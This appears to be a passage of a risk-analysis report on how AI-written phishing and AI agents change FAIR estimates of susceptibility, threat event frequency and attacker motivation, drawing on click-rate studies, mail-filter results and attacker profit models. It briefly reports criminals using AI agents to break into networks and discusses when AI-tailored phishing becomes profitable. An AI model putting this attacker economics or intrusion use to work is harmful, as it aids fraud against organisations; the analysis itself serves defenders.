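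Old results from such tests may be too reassuring, because attackers now also use AI after the phishing email. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. The agent broke into corporate networks, collected credentials and took sensitive data. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work of an espionage campaign, including movement inside networks.

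These cases don't give a success rate, because they don't include a count of failed attempts. But they do undermine the assumption that AI helps attackers only until the click. An analyst makes that assumption when multiplying last year's susceptibility by the uplift in clicks. If AI also doubled the chance that a click leads to a loss, a click uplift of 2.5 would mean a susceptibility uplift of 5.

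Red-team exercises may miss part of this change. In a 2026 analysis, Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity to categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that directs a whole attack and changes its plan along the way. A company could test its defences against every listed technique without learning how well they work against an agent that combines those techniques quickly.

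### The second route: ranking attackers and defences

When an analyst lacks counts of threat events and losses, The Open Group offers another way to estimate susceptibility:

susceptibility = P(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat capability is the attacker's percentile rank among all attackers in skill and resources. Resistance strength is the percentile of attackers that the defences are expected to stop. The analyst gives each a range, and a simulation repeatedly draws one value from each range and counts how often threat capability is higher.

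The FAIR Institute's examples include a group of attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles of capability and a control with a resistance strength between 70% and 90%. If every value in each range is equally likely, combining the two gives a susceptibility of 2.5%. The attacker's value exceeds 70 one time in five, and in those cases it exceeds the control's value one time in eight.

If the attackers are placed ten percentile points higher, between the 60th and 85th, susceptibility rises to 22.5%, nine times its previous value. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because it is hard to see how anyone could rank a criminal group to within ten points, and the FAIR Institute itself calls threat capability an abstract measurement rather than an empirical one.

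AI adds a further difficulty, because a percentile describes an attacker only in relation to other attackers. If ten attackers have skills from 1 to 10, a defence that stops anyone with a skill of 8 or less has a resistance strength of 80%. If AI then adds two points to everyone's skill, the ranks don't change, but the defence stops only six of the ten, because the attackers who had skills of 7 and 8 now have skills of 9 and 10.

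An analyst who checks only the attackers' ranks will find no change and report the same susceptibility. To get the right answer, the analyst has to lower the resistance strength from 80% to 60%, even though the defence hasn't changed. This adjustment follows from The Open Group's definition, so the method is consistent, but analysts have to rate every relevant control again whenever attackers in general improve.

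Ranks can also change when nobody's skill does. Suppose that, instead of improving the original ten attackers, AI attracts ten beginners with a skill of 1. The attacker who was seventh out of ten is now 17th out of 20, which moves him from the 70th to the 85th percentile. The defence now stops 18 of the 20, so its rating rises from 80% to 90%. If the analyst updates the attacker's rank but leaves the defence at 80%, the model will wrongly predict that this attacker succeeds.

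An absolute scale would avoid these problems. FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* quotes an older definition in which resistance strength is the strength of a control "as compared to a baseline unit of force". On that scale, AI would raise the attackers' capability without changing the rating of an unchanged defence, just as a heavier weight does not change the strength of a rope. But phishing has no agreed unit of force, and The Open Group concedes that security controls in general lack a scale as well defined as the one for ropes. The nearest candidate may be a message's click rate in a standard group of people. Anyone who has measured that rate already has part of susceptibility, so converting it into a rank adds little.

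The best way around the percentile problem is to estimate susceptibility without percentiles. An analyst with suitable records can use the fraction of past threat events that led to losses. If attackers improve, that fraction rises in the new records.

The direct route has a different weakness. Losses are so rare that the estimate is imprecise. Suppose a company has recorded one loss from 10,000 delivered phishing messages. The estimated susceptibility is 0.01%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The company would have to suffer more losses before it could detect a change caused by AI. An experiment can help because clicks are common enough to measure within weeks. An analyst can multiply the historical fraction by the uplift in clicks and by a separate estimate of how AI has changed the later steps. That last estimate will usually be the weakest,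 but the analyst can state it openly instead of hiding it in a percentile.

### One message or a whole campaign

The effect of AI also depends on whether the analyst counts messages or campaigns. If n people each receive one message, and each clicks independently with probability p, then:

P(at least one click) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The inputs can be the headline click rates from Braunschweig, which were 4.1% for the human-written generic message and 10% for LLM spear phishing. Their ratio overstates the effect of personalisation, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of rates.

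| Messages in the campaign | At least one click, p = 4.1% | At least one click, p = 10% | Ratio | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 10% | 2.4 | 0.041 and 0.1 |
| 10 | 34% | 65% | 1.9 | 0.41 and 1 |
| 100 | 98.5% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 4.1 and 10 |

For a single message, the better email more than doubles the chance of a click. In a campaign of 100 messages, it makes almost no difference to the chance of at least one click, because the worse email was already nearly certain to get one. The expected number of clicks still rises by a factor of 2.4.

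Which ratio matters depends on the type of loss. If each success leads to a separate fraudulent payment, the expected number of successes is the right measure. If the attacker needs only one way into the network, extra clicks may add little. But most clicks don't lead to a loss, so AI can still make a difference to large campaigns against networks.

Suppose that each click has a 1% chance of causing a loss. If those chances are independent, a campaign of 100 messages has a 4.0% chance of causing at least one loss at the lower click rate and a 9.5% chance at the higher one, so the ratio is again 2.4. Independence would fit a defence that varies from person to person, such as whether the employee notices something odd about the login page. Now suppose that all the clicks meet the same barrier, which has a 1% chance of failing for all of them at once. An example is a segmented network that keeps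 out intruders from either every office laptop or none. The probabilities are then 0.99% and 1.0%, so the better email gives the attacker almost no advantage. Real companies have defences of both kinds, so the campaign-level uplift should lie between 1.0 and 2.4 if AI changes only the click rate.

The formula also assumes that the messages go to different people. Hydari and colleagues found that staff who had clicked on one simulated message clicked on their next one 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. They attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. Sending ten messages to one person is therefore less likely to succeed than sending one message to each of ten people. In the extreme case where a tenth of the staff always click and the rest never do, ten messages to one randomly chosen person have only a 10% chance of success.

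### When a recipient raises the alarm

More messages also mean more chances for someone to report the attack. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, added this to the campaign calculation. They let c be the chance that a recipient falls for a message, h the chance that a person reports it and m the chance that software flags it. In their model, the attack stays undetected only if nobody and nothing raises the alarm over any of the n messages:

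P(undetected success) = [1 − (1 − c)ⁿ] × [(1 − h)(1 − m)]ⁿ

As the attacker sends more messages, the chance that someone clicks rises and the chance of going undetected falls, so there is a best number to send. In Lohn and Jackson's baseline without AI, each message has a 3% chance of getting a click, a 1.5% chance that a person reports it and a 1% chance that software flags it. The best number is 26 messages, which gives the attacker a 28% chance of succeeding undetected. They then imagine an AI that writes as well as a human spear phisher, so that 30% of people click and only 0.5% report. The best number drops to nine, and the chance of success rises to 84%. If detection software also improves and flags 25% of messages, the best number is two and the chance falls back to 28%.

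In the second case, a tenfold rise in the click rate only triples the attacker's best chance of undetected success. A smaller rise also has a less than proportional effect. With the baseline alarm rates and a click rate of 4.1%, the attacker's best chance is 35%, from sending 23 messages. At a click rate of 10%, it is 54%, from 16 messages, so 2.4 times the clicks gives only 1.6 times the chance of undetected success. An attacker who sent 100 messages would have about an 8% chance at either click rate, because someone or something would almost certainly raise the alarm.

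Lohn and Jackson chose their inputs for illustration, and later measurements fall both above and below them. Hydari and colleagues found that staff reported 5.62% of simulated phishing messages, well above the 1.5% that Lohn and Jackson assumed. Software may catch far fewer phishing emails than they assumed. The university's commercial filters flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested.

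The model also assumes that one report is enough for the defenders to find every other message, though Lohn and Jackson admit this may not hold. A reported campaign doesn't count as an undetected success, even if somebody clicked an hour before the report. But an attacker who can reach valuable data within that hour may not care about the report, and AI agents that work quickly inside a network would make reporting less useful. The 28% and 84% are therefore chances of undetected success, and the chance of causing a loss could be higher or lower.

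Some staff are also much more likely to report messages than others. In the data from Hydari and colleagues, staff who had reported one message reported their next one 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for everyone else. A campaign with a handful of recipients may by chance miss all of these habitual reporters, but one sent to the whole company will reach them.

Phishing experiments often deliberately limit warnings and reports from staff. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which covers more than 13,000 simulated emails sent during 2024, describes dividing staff into 30 groups partly to keep colleagues from warning one another. At Braunschweig, the notice before the test told staff to delete suspicious messages. These are sensible ways to measure individual behaviour, but an analyst who uses the resulting click rates in a campaign model has to find the reporting rate elsewhere. A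 company that gives its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails can get that rate from its own records.

If Lohn and Jackson are right that the best campaign against one company contains only a few messages, automating it saves the attacker little work, since a person could write nine good emails in an afternoon. They suggest that automation is useful for sending a few good messages to each of many organisations, including ones that were previously too obscure to attract individual attention.

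## Threat event frequency: what mail records show and miss

A more convincing phishing email adds to a company's expected loss only if it reaches an inbox, so an analyst using FAIR also has to estimate how many do. The analyst can start with the company's own mail system, since every message passes through it, but the phishing messages that reach an inbox are mostly the ones that the company's filter failed to recognise.

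### What a company can count

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway log | Every message that arrived, and which ones the filter blocked | Which of the delivered messages were phishing |
| User reports | Delivered messages that an employee found suspicious | Phishing that nobody noticed or bothered to report |
| Confirmed incidents | Attacks that the security team investigated | Most failed attempts, and successes that nobody detected |

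The number of blocked messages is the easiest figure to obtain, but it doesn't measure threat event frequency if the analyst counts only delivered messages as threat events. If the gateway blocked 50,000 phishing messages last year, multiplying that number by Braunschweig's 10.4% click rate would predict 5,200 clicks on emails that nobody received. An increase in blocked messages is also hard to interpret, because attackers may have sent more or the filter may have improved and let fewer through.

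User reports come closer to measuring threat event frequency. In the study by Hydari and colleagues, university staff reported simulated phishing at a rate of 5.62%. If a company's employees report real phishing at the same rate, 56 reported messages in a year would mean that about 1,000 reached inboxes. This estimate is weak because the reporting rate varies a great deal between people and probably between companies. One report can also help the security team find other copies of the same message in the log. That works less well if a language model has reworded every copy, although the copies may still share a sender or a web address.

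A company with two ways of finding missed phishing can estimate how many messages both missed. Suppose employees reported 60 messages and a later scan of all mailboxes found 50, with 10 messages on both lists. The scan found one in six of the reported messages. If it also found one in six of all phishing messages, there were 300 in total, and both searches missed 200 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but a well-written message is likely to get past both employees and software, so 300 is probably too low, and the error would be largest for the messages that AI has improved most.

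Payment fraud creates another counting problem. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that 87–92% of the first messages in business email compromise were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3–8% explicitly requested money or documents. A log search for payment requests would therefore miss most attempts at the opening stage. For this kind of fraud, it makes more sense to count each conversation as one threat event, provided that susceptibility is also estimated per conversation.

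### How much the filter misses

At Braunschweig, the commercial filters flagged only one of the 3,949 emails tested, so a count based on detections would have missed the other 3,948. An analyst could try to correct such a count by dividing it by the detection rate, but a single detection gives a very poor estimate of that rate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one in 156,000 to one in 700, so the corrected count could be anywhere from 700 to 156,000 times the number detected.

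The figure suggests that a filter can detect little from wording alone, but it is a poor estimate of a general detection rate. The university had whitelisted the researchers' server, and Czybik and colleagues don't explain how the filter came to examine these 3,949 emails. If the whitelist was active, we can learn almost nothing about the filter from this result. The emails' links also led to a harmless training page, whereas a real attacker's might lead to a fake login page that a filter could recognise. The researchers add that sender names could have given the campaign away once a pattern emerged.

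Another test shows how much the count depends on the filter. Teesside University describes an experiment with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%, so the same attacks would have produced about 57 detections at Yahoo, nine at Gmail and three at Outlook. Yahoo's filter also flagged 58–66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so many of its detections in ordinary use might be harmless mail. A company that changed its mail provider could see its phishing count rise or fall by a large factor even if attackers sent the same emails.

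### Attacks outside the company's mail

Some attacks never pass through the mail gateway. Microsoft notes that messages in Teams, its workplace chat program, typically bypass it. By the end of June 2026, attackers were attempting nearly ten times as many malicious Teams calls per week as in mid-2025. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the industry association APWG, which collects phishing reports, says one member company saw text-message phishing rise 40% and voice phishing rise 20% in one quarter. These growth rates come without totals, so an analyst can't use them to work out how many attacks a mail log misses.

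The attacks that mail records miss may also succeed more often than the ones they capture. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that in phishing simulations, the median success rate for voice, text and similar channels was 40% higher than for email, though the non-email results came from only 35 campaigns.

Phishing attempts through private accounts are even harder to count. A message to an employee's personal mailbox or social media account usually leaves nothing in the employer's records, even if the attacker is after a work password. The company may learn of the attempt only if it succeeds or the employee mentions it. An analyst who has only mail records can still estimate a scenario limited to company email, but should not present the result as the company's whole phishing risk.

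### Attackers who never write

Even a log of every phishing message on every channel would show only the attackers who acted, not those who found an address but sent nothing.

Suppose two firms each received 20 phishing messages last year, each from a different attacker. At the first firm, 1,000 attackers had obtained the email address and 2% of them wrote. At the second, 40 had obtained it and half of them wrote. The firms' mail logs look the same because they record only the product of contact frequency and probability of action. Website logs wouldn't separate the two factors either, because an attacker reading the staff page looks much like a customer, and one who bought the address from someone else may never have visited the site.

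The Open Group defines a contact event as the moment an attacker establishes a physical or virtual connection to the asset. On a strict reading, finding an email address might not count, and contact would begin only when the message arrives. Every contact would then be an attack, so the probability of action would always be 100%. This simplifies the arithmetic, but contact frequency would now depend on the attacker's decision whether to write, which is no easier to observe.

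A practitioner can reply that nobody needs to separate the two factors. Measuring threat event frequency directly, instead of contact frequency, is the standard's example of working at a higher level of the tree. If attackers behave next year as they did last year, both firms should expect about 20 messages, regardless of how many people looked at the address.

Direct estimation still needs a range that accounts for phishing messages arriving in campaigns. If a company receives an average of 240 messages a year and each arrives independently, a Poisson distribution puts 95% of years between about 210 and 270. If the messages instead arrive in an average of 12 independent campaigns of 20 messages each, the 95% range is about 120 to 380. An analyst who treats every message as independent will be far too confident in last year's count.

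The practitioner's reply fails when attackers change their behaviour. The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are "independently identically distributed", and a forecast from past counts relies on that distribution staying the same. Suppose AI makes phishing so cheap that every attacker who finds an address now writes to it. The first firm's 20 messages become 1,000, and the second firm's 20 become 40. Threat event frequency rises 50-fold at the first firm and doubles at the second, although their past records were the same. If contact frequency doesn't change, threat event frequency can rise at most by a factor of one divided by the old probability of action, and neither firm can find that probability in its log.

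Phishing volume can change quickly. In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that supplies criminals with phishing tools. Messages linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. A June forecast based on the 2025 counts would have been more than twelve times too high for this source, though it accounted for under 1% of the phishing that Microsoft detects. A rise could be just as abrupt. An estimate based only on the latest months reflects changes sooner, but one large campaign also affects it more.

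### Published totals

Published totals are an uncertain substitute for poor internal records, because the main reports of 2026 disagree about whether phishing is rising or falling. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter, 10% more than in the first, and its June total was the highest for any month since April 2023. Microsoft detected 7.6 billion email phishing threats in the same quarter, but its monthly count fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June.

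Both can be right because they count different things. APWG defines an "attack" as a unique reported phishing website, and a handful of emails or millions may link to the same site. Its total also depends on people's ability to report phishing, and APWG says mail systems sometimes block the phishing emails that users try to forward to it. Microsoft counts what its software detects, so its total excludes the phishing that the software misses and can change when the detection rules change. Neither number is a rate per employee or per mailbox, which a company would need to predict its own share.

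The second-quarter total for 2026 was the highest since the second quarter of 2025, when APWG counted 1,130,393 attacks, and was 5% below that figure. APWG's report calls it the highest since the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter had only 892,494 attacks. APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of about 1%. Language models improved greatly over that period without a matching increase in reported phishing sites. This is weak evidence against a large rise in volume, since attackers could be sending many more emails for each site.

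The number of phishing reports can also change at a different rate from the number of attacks. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) lists 1,536,540 reports for February to April 2026, but 1,028,332 attacks. Reports rose by 43% in the following three months. An analyst who used that figure as the growth in attacks would be assuming that the share of duplicate reports had not changed.

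The figures for business email compromise conflict more sharply. Microsoft saw fake invoice requests fall by 67% in May and another 77% in June, to less than 0.4% of all business email compromise. Fortra, a security company that supplies data to APWG, saw attempts to obtain a wire transfer rise by 88% over the quarter. Fortra attributes much of the rise to a single gang, which uses fake invoices for executive coaching. The two companies protect different customers, and Microsoft classifies attacks by the content of the first email, while Fortra classifies them by how the criminals want to be paid. A firm that used either trend to adjust its own threat event frequency could easily move it in the wrong direction.

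Verizon's report covers attacks that had consequences. It draws on almost a hundred contributors and includes more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, over 22,000 of them confirmed data breaches. Phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. The number of attempts may still have changed, because if attempts had doubled while the success rate halved, phishing would have caused just as many breaches. The share also depends on how common other methods are, and the exploitation of software flaws has grown to 31%. An analyst can't work out threat event frequency from a record of breaches without already knowing susceptibility.

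### How much malicious email AI writes

The text of the emails provides a different kind of evidence. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) was the first large-scale attempt to measure how much malicious email is written by language models. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, used emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda had identified as unsolicited or malicious.

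Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) therefore measures its detector's error rate on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers assumed that people had written all of these, so any that the detector flagged as AI-written counted as false positives. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise. The 51% covers all spam, most of which is advertising or crude fraud, though it is sometimes repeated as a figure for phishing.

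The old emails settle only one of the two errors a detector can make. If f is the share of emails that it flags, q the share of human emails that it flags by mistake and s the share of AI emails that it catches, then:

AI-written share = (f − q) ÷ (s − q)

Suppose a detector flags 14% of emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The true share of AI-written emails is 13% if the detector catches all of them, but 27% if it catches only half. The researchers tested their detectors on emails they had generated themselves, but criminals may use other models or edit the text afterwards. The researchers took their estimates from their most precise detector and regard these estimates as conservative.

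A bigger problem for FAIR is that these were emails Barracuda had caught, while threat events are the emails that reach an inbox. Barracuda suggests that the polish of AI-written emails probably helps them get past filters. Suppose AI writes half of all malicious email, and a filter catches 90% of the human-written half but only 80% of the AI-written half. AI would then account for 47% of the caught emails and 67% of the delivered ones. If AI does help with evasion, a study of caught email understates AI's share of threat events.

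An analyst needs to know how many attacks would not have happened without AI, but even a perfect detector would show only who used it. The team estimates that models wrote about 140 of every 1,000 fraudulent business emails in April 2025. If criminals would have written those 140 themselves, AI added no emails and the uplift is 1.0. If none of the 140 would otherwise have existed, the uplift is 1,000 ÷ 860, or 1.16. The same calculation for spam gives a range of 1.0 to about 2.0. These limits assume that AI did not affect the number of human-written emails. It could have reduced that number by drawing criminals into other work, or increased it by finding targets for people to write to.

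The content of the emails suggests the uplift was nearer the lower limit. AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were about as urgent. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies. Someone who uses a model to correct the English in a message would probably have sent it anyway. But the team also found reworded variants of the same message, apparently made to test which worked best, and some of those might not have existed without AI.

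Automation can also raise the volume of phishing without any sign of a language model. On June 1, 2026, Microsoft observed a criminal email more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script inserted a fake executive sender name and the recipient's address into each message, then sent it through a commercial email service. The campaign averaged 1.6 recipients per organisation, so it would have added only one or two entries to a typical company's log.

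More recent figures suggest that AI's share has grown since the Columbia and Barracuda study ended. PhishFort's *Digital Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) cites data from Hoxhunt, another security company, in which AI-generated phishing stayed below 5% for most of 2025, jumped 14-fold in one month over the winter holidays and then remained high. The figure of under 5% is hard to compare with the earlier 14% and 51% because the companies sampled different emails and used different signs of AI. Decarne's *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses* cites Verizon's full report as finding that the amount of AI-assisted text in malicious emails has doubled, with no measurable increase so far in phishing's success rate. A larger AI share raises the upper limit on AI's contribution to volume. At 70%, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.3.

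### The "135% rise"

Some published figures appear to measure the extra volume directly. In their post for the FAIR Institute, Gust and Smilanich advise analysts to adjust their models for a "135% rise in spam emails in early 2023". They took the number from the Wall Street Journal, which took it from a report by Darktrace, a cybersecurity company. In the Journal passage they quote, the rise was in spam "with markedly improved English-language grammar and syntax", but their modelling advice omits that qualification.

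The omission changes the meaning. If well-written emails made up 2% of spam in January, a 135% rise in them would increase total spam by only 2.7%. An analyst who multiplied threat event frequency by 2.35 would mistake a change in the style of some emails for a change in the total number. The 135% figure also covers spam sent to one company's clients, not phishing delivered to inboxes. Darktrace suggested the link to AI, and the passage's only evidence for it is the timing and the better grammar.

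The comparison also covers only January to February 2023, and monthly figures can change that much for other reasons. Microsoft's count of business email compromise rose by 121% between March and April 2026, apparently because of a few large campaigns, and fell by 62% in May. Just before repeating the 135% figure, Gust and Smilanich give the better advice to check month by month whether the company's own inboxes have received more phishing.

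## Probability of action: attacker intent and access to AI models

A criminal who has found a company's email addresses still has to decide whether to write to them. The Open Group lists three drivers of that decision: the value the attacker expects, the effort the attack will take and the risk of detection or capture. Each driver depends on the attacker's own view, so a criminal who wrongly believes that a firm has millions in an easily emptied account will act on that belief.

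An experiment can measure part of the effort, because the researchers do some of the same work as a criminal. It provides no direct evidence of how criminals perceive the value or the risk.

### What three cents buys

At Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 tailored messages in 50.5 hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, plus $20 for web searches, the total cost was about $120, or about three cents per message. Each message took about 45 seconds to generate, compared with seven minutes by hand.

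The money this saves depends on what the attacker's time is worth. Heiding and colleagues use average hourly wages of $34.55 in the United States and $2.25 worldwide. Seven minutes of the attacker's time costs $4.03 at the US wage, about 130 times as much as using the language model, and $0.26 at the worldwide wage, about 9 times as much.

The three-cent figure excludes several costs. Someone has to write and test the software, register the fake senders' domains and get the messages past a spam filter. Heiding and colleagues put the domains at roughly one cent per email, because filters learn to block overused domains. They estimate that their own tool took 260 hours to build. An experiment therefore gives a fair idea of the cost of one more message, but not of the startup cost.

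### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Whether a cheaper message leads to more attacks depends on why attackers were holding back. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares two invented criminals. Carl attacks everyone at once, and his costs barely rise when he doubles the number of people he attacks. Klara works on each target individually, so her costs double. The same formula gives the reward for both:

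reward = people attacked × share who fall for it × average value per victim

Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each target can attack 386 people. To match the spammer's earnings, the targeted attacker needs an expected gain per target (success rate multiplied by average gain per victim) about 900,000 times the spammer's. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalisation raised the success rate from 16% to 72%, a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of about 200,000 would have to come from richer victims.

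Klara therefore needs wealth to be concentrated in a few people whom she can identify. Herley notes in his 2010 paper that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. Attacking anyone else lowers her average return, so she never attacks most people, however weak their defences are.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use a similar argument to explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm. A mass attack has to pay on average, including all the attempts that fail:

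expected profit = (1 − chance that the bank stops the fraud) × sum over all targets of (chance of success × gain) − cost of the attack

An attack can lose money overall even when some targets are profitable, because the attacker can't tell in advance which targets those are. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, and a criminal who knows the name can sometimes empty a bank account. But finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

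Language models weaken this argument because they make it cheap to research a million people. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) classed spear phishing as non-scalable because each target takes effort. Automated spear phishing still fits that definition, since twice as many messages need twice as much computing, but the cost per target is now so low that the classification poorly predicts who gets attacked.

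Herley's later paper provides a way to calculate the difference. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. If a success brings in $1,000 after all other costs and each handmade message costs $4.03, about one attack in 250 has to succeed for him to break even, so the feature must be 40 times as common. That is still demanding, since the corresponding figure for mammograms in detecting cancer is about 14.5. At three cents per message, only one attack in 33,000 has to succeed. The attacker can then write to everybody and still make a profit, so a firm that was never worth a handmade message starts to receive tailored ones.

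Competition would reduce that profit. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals who break into the same account have to share what is in it. If AI makes the same attack cheap for everyone, this happens more often and each victim is worth less to each attacker.

### When tailoring pays

An attacker who already sends generic phishing will switch to tailored messages if the extra clicks are worth more than the extra cost:

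extra cost per message < (tailored click rate − generic click rate) × chance that a click leads to a payout × (payout − cost of collecting it)

The last two terms together are the value of a click. The break-even points below use the Braunschweig click rates for people with public profiles.

| Who tailors the message | Extra cost per message | Extra clicks per 100 messages | Value of a click needed to break even |
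|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | $0.03 | 4.5 | $0.66 |
| Person at the global average wage | $0.26 | 18.4 | $1.43 |
| Person at the US average wage | $4.03 | 18.4 | $22 |

Heiding and colleagues assume that a click has a 2.35% chance of leading to a payout of $136. A click is then worth $3.20 if collecting the money costs nothing. On those assumptions, using a language model to tailor phishing messages is easily profitable, but paying someone US wages to do it is not. Tailoring by hand is also profitable at the global average wage, so cheap models matter less where skilled labour is cheap.

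Tailoring each message for three cents costs far too much for some kinds of crime. The pill-selling spam campaign in Herley's example earned $0.000008 per message. If tailoring multiplied its success rate by 4.5, the gain would be about $0.00003 per message, a thousandth of the cost of tailoring. To profit from tailoring, an attacker has to expect much more money from each victim than a pill seller does.

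### Why cashing out can remain the bottleneck

If collecting the money costs $110 of the $136, the value of a click falls to $0.61 and even the language model's tailoring loses money.

Herley's later paper explains why collection is expensive. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Criminals therefore recruit money mules, who receive a stolen payment in their own account and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits the business of stealing bank passwords, and cites as support reports that stolen credentials sell for a fraction of a penny on the dollar.

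Suppose a gang has enough money mules to collect ten payments a month, and 1% of clicks produce a payment it could collect. It needs about 17,000 generic messages to reach ten payments, or about 9,600 tailored ones. With domains at a cent per message, the generic campaign costs about $170. The tailored one costs about $385 and brings in the same ten payments, so the gang has no reason to switch. If it did switch, it would send 43% fewer messages, susceptibility would rise, and the number of losses would stay the same. An analyst who raised susceptibility without lowering threat event frequency would wrongly predict more losses.

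This limit applies to stolen bank passwords more than to other scenarios. In business email compromise, one mule account can receive a much larger payment, so a gang with few mules could still gain a lot by using tailored messages to target larger invoices. AI might also help gangs recruit mules. An experiment that ends at the click doesn't measure either effect.

### Estimates of attackers' profits

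Unlike most researchers, Heiding and colleagues estimated the attacker's profit. For each type of email, they combined the click rate among their 101 volunteers with the time the email took to produce, the running costs and a $136 payout from industry estimates. They could find no credible figure for the chance that a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from online marketing: 0.6% for real estate as the low case, a median of 2.35%, and 7.9% for food and beverages as the high case. They then subtracted what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job.

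| Conversion rate and wage | Human expert, profit per hour | Fully automated AI, profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, US wage | –$33.7 | –$11.2 |
| 2.35%, US wage | –$31.1 | $65.7 |
| 7.9%, US wage | –$22.9 | $309.6 |
| 0.6%, global wage | –$1.4 | $21.1 |
| 2.35%, global wage | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| 7.9%, global wage | $9.4 | $341.9 |

At the global wage and the median conversion rate, AI raises profit per hour about 80-fold. Profit per recipient rises only from about $0.60 to $1.63, because most of the gain comes from reaching 60 people an hour instead of two. A criminal with an endless list of targets would care about the hourly profit, but one interested in a single company would care about the profit per recipient.

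These profits depend heavily on the 54% click rate. At Braunschweig's 10.4% click rate and the median conversion rate, a phisher on US wages would earn about $18 an hour less than in an ordinary job, and one on the global wage would earn about $15 an hour more.

Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. In the median case at US wages, just two and a half hours of work per payout would eliminate the $65.7 profit, as would three and a half minutes per click if the phisher had to handle every click individually.

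The cost of building the tool, $16,120 for 260 hours at $62 an hour, also affects whether an attack is profitable. Valuing the phisher's own time at the global wage of $2.25 an hour, Heiding and colleagues calculate that an AI operation breaks even after 9,878 recipients at the median conversion rate. They also write that AI beats human experts for groups of around 5,000, whatever the conversion rate, but this is inconsistent with their inputs. At 5,000 recipients and the median rate, the AI operation would still have lost about $8,000, whereas the expert would have earned about $3,000, although it would have taken 2,500 hours. AI becomes more profitable than the expert at roughly 16,000 recipients. However, this assumes that the programmer earns a US engineer's wage. If the programmer also earned $2.25 an hour, AI would overtake the expert before 600 recipients, and a criminal who bought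 or copied a finished tool might need fewer still.

The exact break-even point is therefore not much use as an input to FAIR. The analysis makes it plausible that automation turns some unprofitable phishing profitable, but it can't show what share of attackers will act.

It also covers only attackers who want money. Heiding and colleagues exclude espionage and sabotage, and Florêncio and Herley exclude revenge, curiosity and fame. A spy who wants one engineer's files may be willing to spend a week on a single email, so a drop in cost from $4 to $0.03 would hardly affect the decision to attack.

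### The risk of getting caught

Researchers who send phishing emails do so with permission. At Braunschweig, the administration, the data protection officers and the staff council all approved the test, so the researchers did not have to weigh the risk of arrest.

The risk of conviction may matter more to a criminal than the cost of computing. Suppose he believes that a campaign of 5,000 messages carries a one in 1,000 chance of conviction, and he would pay $200,000 to avoid being convicted. The expected penalty is $200, or four cents per message, which is more than the language model costs. A criminal in a country that never prosecutes such cases might put the penalty at zero.

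Perceived risk also affects which model the attacker uses. Czybik and colleagues assumed that an attacker would avoid online services such as ChatGPT to preserve secrecy, although ChatGPT produced better profiles. A cautious criminal might accept a lower click rate for privacy, while a reckless one would use the stronger model. The drivers of probability of action can therefore also change susceptibility.

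### Access to a model

FAIR has no separate factor for access to tools, but it helps to keep access apart from intent. If a is the share of attackers who can use a suitable model, then:

probability of action = a × P(act | access) + (1 − a) × P(act | no access)

Suppose attackers act on 10% of their contacts if they have a suitable model and on 2% if they don't. The probability of action is then 10% if all attackers have access and 6% if half do. In an experiment, the share with access is 100% by design, because the researchers start with a working model.

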